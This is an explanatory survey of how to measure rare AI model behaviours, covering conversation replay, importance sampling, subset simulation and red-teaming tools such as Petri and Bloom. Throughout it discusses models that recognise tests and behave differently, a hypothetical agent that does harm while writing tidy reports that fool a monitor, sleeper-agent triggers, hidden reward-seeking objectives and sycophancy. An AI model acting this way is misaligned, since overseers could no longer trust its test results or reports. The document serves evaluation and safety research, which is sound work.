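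A larger sample would lower the floor, but it would not add uses that are absent from past conversations. If a new model can read email and the old one could not, nobody will have asked for that in the old conversations. People may also ask a more capable model for different things. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. They also had to leave out some kinds of use, including business accounts, the programming interface and any conversation with an attached file. A failure triggered by attachments would be missing from the replay at any sample size.

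To test how older data affects forecasts, the researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Forecasts from WildChat picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, only modestly above chance. WildChat may still be the best option for outside auditors, who have no access to private conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They had a separate model compare real and simulated continuations and pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model also had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date,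 past tool responses and read-only network services.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than in real use. If a model behaves differently in tests, held-out test transcripts can all lack a behaviour that appears in real use, however many there are.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The harm rate is then 0.01 × 1% = 0.01% in tests and 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% in real use, which is 95 times higher. Adding more tests only narrows the confidence interval around 0.01%.

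The recognition rates in this example are close to measured ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In alignment tests, 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts contained explicit reasoning about being in such a test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

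Li and colleagues used a more varied set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families had the highest value in its family. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly.

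A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched the internal activations of six open models for a direction that separates tests from real use. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator, then tested it on real conversations and MASK, an honesty benchmark. The best layer in every model had an AUROC above 0.7, although picking the best of many layers inflates this figure somewhat. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign in the text of awareness of being tested.

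It is less clear that such a direction represents awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that these probes respond overwhelmingly to the typical benchmark format and don't generalise to free-form prompts. But even a model that reacts only to format would give biased test results if the format changes its behaviour.

Evaluation awareness can bias test results in either direction. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because no real harm seems possible. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* links the direction to what the model thinks is being tested. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability rather than safety. A developer therefore can't correct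 for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every test result.

There is some evidence that awareness of being tested causes the change in behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its remarks about being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But the alteration may also have affected refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) makes this objection and identifies neurons involved in both refusal and remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain and probably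 differs between models.

Replay removes many of the cues that a conversation is a test. GPT-5.2 called 5.1% of replayed conversations tests, nearly the same rate as for real ones. But those replays were of GPT-5.2's own conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and the new model might notice the difference. Li and colleagues found that the original model still influenced the scores even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. A developer could check for this by asking the new model to classify its own replays as tests or real conversations.

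### A behaviour that nobody labelled

Even tests with real users can miss a behaviour if nobody measures it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release.

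The offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was close to ideal as held-out data because it combined the new model with current users and real conversations. But it measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Flattery should have counted against the update, but it can improve all three measures and so may have made the results look better.

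None of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

Sycophancy was not rare in this model, and the test conversations very likely contained it, but it was not labelled. A calibration map fitted to the thumbs-up ratings could have predicted them perfectly without giving any information about sycophancy. Better sampling would not have helped unless someone had also read the replies for problems that no metric tracked. By 2026, the 20 behaviours in the deployment simulation included two that are closely related to sycophancy, emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs.

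### Labelling outputs that raise no alarm

After release, a developer can collect new labels from real use. Labelling only the outputs that the monitor flags takes the least extra work, since reviewers have to read those anyway, but they will then never label a behaviour whose scores are too low to be flagged.

Suppose the monitor reads a million transcripts a week and flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read every flagged transcript and find 6,000 harmful ones. The other 990,000 transcripts are in the lowest band. When mode B makes up 1 in 10,000 of that band, the band contains about 1,100 harmful transcripts, and the monitor catches 85% of all harmful transcripts. When mode B rises to 2%, the band contains about 18,800 harmful transcripts, and the monitor catches only 24%. The reviewers see no difference, because 60% of the flagged transcripts are harmful in both cases. Refitting the map each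 week wouldn't help, since none of the new labels come from the lowest band.

The developer can also remove this blind spot by having reviewers label a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag. In a weekly sample of 1,000, they would find an average of 1.1 harmful transcripts under the old mix and 19 under the new one. If the developer investigates whenever reviewers find five or more harmful transcripts, the chance of a false alarm in any week is about 0.5% under the old mix, and an investigation is practically certain once mode B reaches 2%. If reviewers find 19, the developer can estimate that the monitor missed between 11,000 and 29,000 harmful transcripts that week.

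If 1,000 randomly sampled unflagged transcripts are all harmless, the harm rate among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 3,000 harmful transcripts a week. Random labelling is therefore good at catching behaviours that have become common without being flagged, but not ones that are still rare.

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues graded a sample of 700,000 of its conversations, whether or not a monitor had flagged them. A sample that large was feasible because a language model did the grading. A model grader that reads the same text as the monitor may well miss the same cases, so a developer would still want people who can also see the agent's commands to check a few hundred random transcripts that both the grader and the monitor had passed.

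## How can the probability of a rare behaviour be measured once it has been named?

Once a tester has named a behaviour and can recognise it, the obvious way to measure its probability is to sample outputs and count. If the true probability is P and the tester draws n outputs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of P, is

√((1 − P) / (nP)).

Estimating a probability P with a relative standard error of 10% takes n ≈ 100 / P outputs. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about a million outputs, of which roughly 100 will show the behaviour. Only 30,000 outputs are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out, finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

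### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing outputs from a different model, called the *proposal*, which shows the behaviour more often. The tester then corrects for the difference between the models. For a single query, let p(r) be the probability that the original model gives response r, and q(r) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(r) be 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

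P = Σ p(r) h(r) = Σ q(r) × [p(r) / q(r)] × h(r).

The sum on the right is an average over responses from the proposal, in which each response that shows the behaviour counts with weight w(r) = p(r) / q(r). The tester therefore draws k responses from the proposal and calculates

estimated P = (1 / k) × Σ w(rᵢ) h(rᵢ).

Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token they write. Multiplying these probabilities gives p(r) and q(r) for the whole response.

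Suppose a chatbot can respond to a certain query in only three ways. It can give dangerous instructions as a list, give them inside a story, or refuse.

| Response | Original model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.00006 | 0.40 | 0.00015 |
| Story | 0.00004 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.50 | about 2 |

The true probability of dangerous instructions is 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 responses from the proposal contains about 400 lists and 100 stories, so the estimate is

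(400 × 0.00015 + 100 × 0.0004) / 1,000 = 0.0001.

With this proposal, about 150 responses are enough for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with a million from the original model.

### When the proposal misses one form of the behaviour

The derivation divides by q(r), so if the original model can produce a response that shows the behaviour, the proposal must be able to produce it too. Suppose a different proposal writes lists half the time, refuses half the time and never writes stories. Each list has a weight of 0.00012, and the estimate from 1,000 responses is about 0.00006, with a 95% interval from 0.000056 to 0.000064. The true value, 0.0001, is far outside this interval. Drawing more responses would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, and nothing in the sample would show that the original model can write stories.

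A proposal that very rarely writes stories is almost as bad. If it writes one in 100,000 responses, each story has a weight of 4. In 99% of tests with 1,000 responses, no story appears and the estimate is again about 0.00006. In the other 1%, one story raises the estimate to about 0.004, which is 40 times too high. The method is unbiased because the estimates average out to the true value over many tests, but a single test will very probably give an underestimate that looks precise. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

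A common safeguard is to take some of the samples from the original model. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, notes that this limits how large the weights can get. If one response in ten comes from the original model, the mixture produces every response at least a tenth as often as the original does, so no weight can exceed 10. This meets the formal condition, but it doesn't make the missing form much easier to find. If the proposal never writes stories, 4 in a million responses from the mixture will be stories, so a test with 1,000 responses has a 0.4% chance of including one.

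### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful responses. They took 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and used them without any tricks for getting round a model's refusals. For each query, they generated one response by always picking the model's most likely next token, and then 10,000 by ordinary random sampling. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of queries with at least one harmful response.

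| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share rose 6- to 60-fold. Repeated sampling also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 responses each.

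Even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the count of queries with at least one harmful response, though. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of queries would have at least one flagged response even if the model never produced a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer false alarms than that, since a uniform rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced more flagged queries. But the rate may be higher on other models' responses, and Angell and colleagues list judge errors among the limitations of their method.

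To make the proposal, they altered each model internally so that it was more likely to produce harmful responses. They kept the proposal close to the original model by blending the two models' predictions and by letting the original finish some responses. The internal changes require access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not make them to a model available only through a company's interface.

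Importance sampling generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also applied it to sycophancy and invented facts in two models, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each behaviour. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

The study claims that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but its evidence is weak at that level. A query with this probability produces an average of one harmful response in 10,000 and has a 37% chance of producing none, and the main comparison excludes queries that produced none. Even at 1 in 1,000, the 95% interval from 10,000 responses runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The study is therefore good evidence for the method at probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and above. Some of its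 estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by plain sampling.

Other methods don't need a proposal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They periodically move their sampling budget towards partly written responses that seem, from the model's internal representations, more likely to end in the rare event.

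### Rewording the query

A precise estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the probability for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

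Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, and a very low estimate for the original wording could be too low for the reason described above. But plain sampling confirmed that rewording can make harmful responses more likely. For each query in a subset of 100, the researchers drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

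Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the reworded queries to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every original query had rewordings in both parts. The test shows that the estimates extend to new wordings of the same questions, which is easier than predicting the response to a new question.

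### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Subset simulation*, a method from engineering, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the event is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Any response that long has also passed 645 tokens, and before that 440, so

P(≥ 20,000) = P(≥ 440) × P(≥ 645 | ≥ 440) × P(≥ 20,000 | ≥ 645).

Each factor is much larger than the product, so it takes fewer samples to estimate.

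*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, a tool built on this idea. It needs only a model's responses, not its weights or token probabilities. RareTrap varies the prompts, and for most of the models the response to each prompt is fixed, so it measures how common the dangerous prompts are.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from a fixed source and measure the severity of each response, such as its length.
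2. Set a threshold that the most severe 10% of responses reach, and keep the 100 prompts that produced them.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, and accept a change only if the new response still reaches the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the prompts as common, relative to each other, as they are in the original source. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the responses reach the target severity.
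5. Multiply 0.1 for each intermediate threshold by the final share of responses that reach the target.

The thresholds of 440 and 645 tokens come from a test of Qwen3-14B. In the last set of 1,000 prompts, 331 produced at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 ≈ 0.0033. The test used 2,800 responses. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about nine cases, which is enough for a rough estimate, so the method's advantage here is small, but it grows as events become rarer. If the 1,000 prompts at each stage were independent, 5,500 responses could estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million responses for the same precision. The real error is larger because prompts that descend from the same survivor tend to be similar.

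Eshra and colleagues studied two behaviours that waste computing resources, over-generation and degenerate repetition. They defined over-generation as a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and measured degenerate repetition from the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences that a response repeats. They tested ten open models on both behaviours, but tested two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only on over-generation. With prompts from the same source, the open models' probability of over-generation ranged from 0.1% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. At their highest tested reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 had a probability of 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 0.03%. Claude's figure probably reflects its provider's safety filter as well as the model, because the filter blocked 73% of the original prompts.

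These percentages depend on very artificial prompts. RareTrap turns 200 random numbers into 40 tokens by picking the nearest tokens in the vocabulary of a second language model, the surrogate, so the prompts may not make sense. Changing the surrogate could change the same model's probability by a factor of nearly 60. For an older Nemotron model, the probability of over-generation was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues warn readers to treat their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results can still be used to compare models if the source of prompts is held fixed.

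The researchers checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four cases, with five runs each, and its average estimate was within the 95% interval in every case. They claim accuracy only for probabilities in the range they checked. The method can stall when many responses have the same severity. In one sensitivity test on Qwen3-14B, the length threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages, and the researchers report no estimate for that test.

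Subset simulation works best when severity rises gradually on the way to the event. Suppose an unusual phrase triggers a 20,000-token response, but prompts that nearly contain the phrase get ordinary short ones. The prompts that survive the early stages are then no closer to the phrase than any others, and the method will probably miss it. The Gumbel-tail forecasts described earlier have the same weakness when there is a separate mode. Many behaviours also have no natural scale of severity. An agent either tries to break into a website or does not, so a tester would need some other measure of how close it came.

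### How closely the samples match real cases

Importance sampling would be easy with a proposal whose harmful responses had the same mix of forms as the original model's. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how close existing methods come to this. They generated 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to each of 20 prompts from real users. They labelled each response for seven behaviours that a text search can recognise, such as using profanity, including a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. This gave them hundreds of real cases for each task to compare with the cases that each method produced.

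They measured the difference in two directions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p_hit(r) be the share of response r among the original model's real cases of the behaviour, and q_hit(r) its share among the cases from the sampler being tested. Then

forward KL = average of log(p_hit(r) / q_hit(r)) over real cases, and

reverse KL = average of log(q_hit(r) / p_hit(r)) over the sampler's cases.

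The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero if the two distributions match exactly. The forward KL is large when the sampler rarely produces some of the real cases, and the reverse KL is large when the sampler produces cases that the original model would rarely produce. In the chatbot example, 60% of the real cases are lists and 40% are stories.

| Sampler's cases | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
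|---|---|---|
| 80% lists, 20% stories | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One story in 50,000, otherwise lists | 3.65 | 0.51 |
| Only lists | infinite | 0.51 |

A sampler that never writes stories still has a modest reverse KL, because every list it writes is realistic. A tester can estimate the reverse KL from the sampler's own cases, but estimating the forward KL requires real cases, which the tester lacks when the behaviour is rare.

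Xun and colleagues found no method that was both faithful and light on computation. Methods that need no training, such as writing a special system prompt or altering the model's activations, took little computation, but their KL divergences stayed high even with more. The best results came from collecting real cases by plain sampling and fine-tuning a copy of the model on them. This approach caught up with the training-free methods only after about a million model runs, and none of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work was clearly better.

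The methods differed widely on one profanity task. Fine-tuning reached a forward KL of 3.1 after 3.7 million runs. The best automatically chosen system prompt had a forward KL of about 25 after 19,000 runs, and some of its output was barely coherent. Altered activations, a version of the approach that Angell and colleagues used, had a forward KL of 50, the benchmark's maximum. They produced the behaviour often enough to qualify in 12 of the 21 tasks. Success depended more on the kind of behaviour than on how rare it was, so the good results for harmful responses may not carry over to other behaviours.

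The forward KL also affects how many samples an estimate needs. By a result that Chatterjee and Diaconis published in 2018, the number is roughly

e^(forward KL) / (share of the sampler's responses that show the behaviour).

With fewer samples than the formula gives, the estimate is likely to be too low. At a forward KL of 25, the formula gives more than 70 billion samples even if every response shows the behaviour. The formula can also give too few samples, because it omits the full theorem's extra term for cases whose weights are far above the typical level (*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, 2026). For the chatbot proposal that writes one story in 100,000 responses, the formula gives about 77 samples, but a tester would need 100,000 to expect one story.

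Xun and colleagues tested this with nearly 5,000 samplers that each produced the behaviour at least 10% of the time, using each one to estimate the behaviour's probability from 960 responses. Among the 1,394 samplers that needed fewer than 960 responses according to the formula, the median estimate was only about 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated the probability, and the underestimate grew with the number of responses they needed. This is good evidence that poor proposals commonly lead to confident underestimates.

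The best method was off by an average factor of about 4 at its largest budget, while the best prompt-based methods were off by a factor of about 20 to 90. Fine-tuning the models was also not worth the effort for anyone who only wanted a probability. In the profanity task, the plain sampling that supplied the training cases would have found roughly 150 of them, enough to estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 8% before any fine-tuning.

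Most of the tasks use a very small model, responses of at most 50 tokens and simple text patterns. In four tasks on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the methods without training still had high KL divergences. All the methods did worse on two more complicated behaviours that a language model had to judge. Xun and colleagues accept that a method that does poorly overall could still work well for a particular behaviour.

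### The labeller's errors

All three approaches start with a definition of the behaviour and a labeller that can recognise it. Angell and colleagues used judge models, Eshra and colleagues used measures of length and repetition, and Xun and colleagues mostly used text searches. None of these approaches would detect a harmful behaviour that nobody had defined; finding one takes a different kind of search.

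A better proposal doesn't make up for a poor labeller. If the labeller recognises dangerous lists but not dangerous stories, the chatbot's estimated probability is 0.00006 even with a perfect proposal. False alarms can do more damage. In the chatbot example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, so a single refusal wrongly labelled as dangerous adds 0.002 to an estimate from 1,000 responses, which is 20 times the true probability. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals, the estimate averages about 0.0011, or 11 times the truth, just as it would with plain sampling. The false-alarm rate must therefore be well below the probability the tester wants to measure.

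In the monitor example, the labeller also has to see the agent's commands, because mode B's tidy reports would mislead it if it read nothing else.

### Adding the samples to the fitting data

Suppose the developer has such a labeller and uses an altered agent to produce 500 mode B transcripts that fall in the monitor's lowest score band. Of these, 450 are harmful. The developer adds them to the 5,000 ordinary labelled transcripts from the band, of which 5 are harmful and none belong to mode B. If the developer refits the calibration map without weights, the band's probability of harm becomes

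(5 + 450) / 5,500 ≈ 8.3%,

which is 76 times the true rate of 0.109%. The map now reflects how many mode B transcripts the developer chose to make.

The developer can correct this with the same kind of weights as for covariate shift, dividing each mode's real share of the band by its share of the combined data. A mode B transcript gets a weight of 0.0001 / (500 / 5,500) = 0.0011, and an ordinary one gets 0.9999 / (5,000 / 5,500) ≈ 1.1. The weighted rate is

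(5 × 1.1 + 450 × 0.0011) / 5,500 ≈ 0.109%.

A perfect map already gave this rate without the new transcripts, so they have not improved a map that receives only the score. They help when the map also receives a feature that helps to separate the modes. If the feature separates them perfectly, the developer can now estimate mode B's harm rate at 90%, with a 95% interval from about 87% to 92%. The original fitting data were consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%.

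The weights are essential because most features are imperfect. The novelty detector from earlier, for example, flags 60% of mode B transcripts and 1% of ordinary ones. In the combined data it flags about 300 mode B transcripts and 50 ordinary ones, and 77% of all those flagged are harmful. With the weights, the estimated harm rate among flagged transcripts is 0.6%, because nearly all flagged transcripts in real use come from ordinary work. If mode B later grows to 2% of the band, the developer can change the weights and get a new estimate of about 50% from the same labels. A random sample of 5,000 transcripts would rarely allow this.

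These weights require an estimate of how common mode B is in real use, which the altered agent's transcripts alone can't provide. The developer could get one by labelling a large random sample of real transcripts, or could instead calculate each transcript's weight from the two models' token probabilities, as in importance sampling. That calculation multiplies the probability ratios for everything the agent wrote over all its steps, so small differences compound. If the altered agent makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% less likely than the original does, the transcript's weight is about 23,000. Keeping the ordinary transcripts in the combined data prevents such large weights, provided that they are a random sample of the original agent's work. By Hesterberg's argument, no weight can then exceed 5,500 / 5,000 = 1.1. But a form of mode B that the altered agent never produces would still be missing.

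Weighting by mode also assumes that the altered agent's mode B transcripts resemble the original agent's. If the altered agent does more obvious harm, 90% of its mode B transcripts might be harmful when the real figure is 60%, and weights that depend only on the mode would not correct that error. The developer can check for this by having reviewers label any real mode B transcripts they find, but even 20 of them would give only a rough harm rate.

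## How can a search find behaviours that nobody has named?

In an open-ended search, people or AI models put the target model into many different situations, examine what it does and follow up anything odd, so they don't need to define the behaviour in advance. Developers call this kind of search red-teaming when the searchers are trying to make the model misbehave.

### What a search can prove

A search might support the claim that the model can show a certain behaviour, that it does so at a certain rate in real use, or that it never does.

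Suppose an auditor gives the agent from the monitor example 300 tasks with impossible deadlines. In 12 of them, the agent does something harmful and then writes a tidy report. Those 12 cases prove that mode B exists, but they don't show how common it is, because the auditor chose tasks that seemed likely to cause trouble. The auditor would find a rate of about 4% whether such deadlines occur in one real task in ten or one in a million.

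Even the existence of a behaviour found by a search needs checking, because some search tools interfere with the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more honest by altering their activations, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. A case is convincing once the behaviour recurs without such interference and a person has confirmed the label.

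If the auditor had found nothing in the 300 tasks, none of the three claims would follow. The rule of three would put the harm rate on tasks like these below 1%, but the rate on other tasks could be very different. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. As Wang, Bau and Wallace point out in *How to train your model organism* (2026), the study measured the behaviour both with and without the trigger. Any number of tests can miss the behaviour if none of them includes the trigger.

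An empty search is still some evidence of absence if the search was likely to find the behaviour. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the behaviour, and let d be the probability that the search finds it if it is there. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(behaviour present | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

Suppose the prior probability that a model has a behaviour is π = 20%, and a search has a d = 90% chance of finding the behaviour if it is there. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability to 2.4%. With d = 20%, the probability falls only to about 17%, and with d = 0 it stays at 20%. It reaches zero only if d = 100%. For a behaviour nobody has named, d is unknown, and researchers usually estimate it by planting behaviours in models and counting how many the searchers find.

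### An audit with Petri

Petri is a widely used open-source tool for automated searches. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and in May 2026 handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how an audit works.

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a scenario. One seed asks for a user near the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans.
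2. An auditor model writes the target's system prompt, sets up any simulated tools and sends the first message. Here the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty his savings and drive to Nevada.
3. The target replies, and the auditor answers as the user or invents the results of the target's tool calls.
4. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. The target has no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
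5. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. Some dimensions rate the audit itself, such as whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario.
6. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and writes new seeds.

The researcher has to name a situation but not the behaviour, because the judge also scores catch-all dimensions for anything concerning. With this approach, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) found cases of *whistleblowing*, where a model reports its organisation's wrongdoing on its own initiative. Models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

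The search still depends heavily on the scenarios people think of. Anthropic found that auditor models were not very good at inventing scenarios from scratch, and that Petri worked best with specific instructions. Models were better at turning one seed into many variants. If no seed involves an agent reporting on its own work, an audit may never elicit mode B.

The comparison in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds and two auditor models, giving 362 transcripts per target, each scored by three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. These scores can rank models but do not measure prevalence. Anthropic warns that the absolute values depend on how many seeds could elicit a behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". For example, if a model misbehaves on 5 of 181 seeds, the rate is 2.8%. Adding 19 seeds that also elicit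 the misbehaviour would raise the rate to 12% without any change in the model.

Rewriting the seeds and filtering out implausible messages made the scenarios more realistic and cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But some targets overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because the auditor had buried it in mundane material, so a clean transcript from such an audit shows only that the target didn't notice the opportunity. When Anthropic handed Petri over, it explained that the third version has an add-on that tests a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use.

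An audit can also miss a behaviour because of the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) argues that existing auditor models may refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful work, which makes the target look safer than it is. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Petri audits of up to 30 turns gave different results from multiple-choice questions about the same fine-tuned models. The paper suggests, but does not test, that short conversations rarely put enough pressure on a model for a trained tendency to appear.

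### From a first case to a rate

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) recommends using Petri to discover cases, then Bloom to measure how widespread the behaviour is once it has been named. Bloom has four stages. First, a model studies a description of the behaviour, with examples if there are any. A model then writes many scenarios that might elicit it. The third stage plays out these scenarios, simulating the user and any tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

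Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours: sycophancy towards delusional users, sabotage under instruction, self-preservation and bias in a model's own favour. Each comparison used three sets of 100 conversations. To check the method, they wrote system prompts that gave a model one of ten quirks. Bloom separated the quirky model from the ordinary one in every case except self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

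The elicitation rate is a frequency over scenarios that a model invented, so it has the same weakness as Petri's scores. To turn it into a prevalence, a developer would have to know how often each kind of scenario occurs in real use. The rate also depends on which model plays the user. One quirky model, which grew peppier as a conversation went on, scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points higher when other models did.

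### Sorting outputs into candidate categories

A large search finds more odd transcripts than anyone can read. *Clustering*, which groups items by similarity without using labels, can suggest which transcripts belong together.

1. Convert each transcript, or a short description of it, into a vector called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. Group the vectors. A common method, k-means, chooses k centres so that the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
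3. Have reviewers read some transcripts from each group and decide whether they share a behaviour. If they do, the reviewers write a definition.
4. Label fresh transcripts with that definition, since the ones that suggested it would be a biased test.

K-means favours large groups. Suppose that 10 mode B transcripts lie 5 units from the centre of a large group of ordinary ones. Giving them their own centre reduces the total squared distance by about 10 × 5² = 250. If another group of 5,000 ordinary transcripts consists of two halves whose centres are 1 unit apart, splitting it reduces the total by 5,000 × 0.5² = 1,250. With only one more centre available, k-means would split the ordinary transcripts, perhaps into Python and JavaScript work, and leave the mode B transcripts in the large group.

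Clustering only the monitor's errors makes rare modes easier to see. Mode B makes up 0.01% of the lowest band but about 8% of the harmful transcripts in it. If reviewers with access to the agent's commands labelled 100,000 transcripts from the band, they would find about 109 harmful ones. About nine of these would be similar cases from mode B, which could well form a visible group. The 5,000 labelled transcripts in the original example contain only about five harmful ones, too few to cluster.

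The groups also depend on whether one embeds the agent's final reports or its commands. A group may reflect a topic or a writing style instead of a behaviour, so someone has to read the examples in it before it becomes a category for labelling.

### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Researchers call a model trained this way a *model organism*. The organisers know the right answer, so they can measure how well the searchers and their tools perform.

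In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which human teams searched for a model's hidden objective. The model secretly pursued high scores from the system used to train it. Three of the four teams found this objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. All the teams studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often such teams would find a different behaviour.

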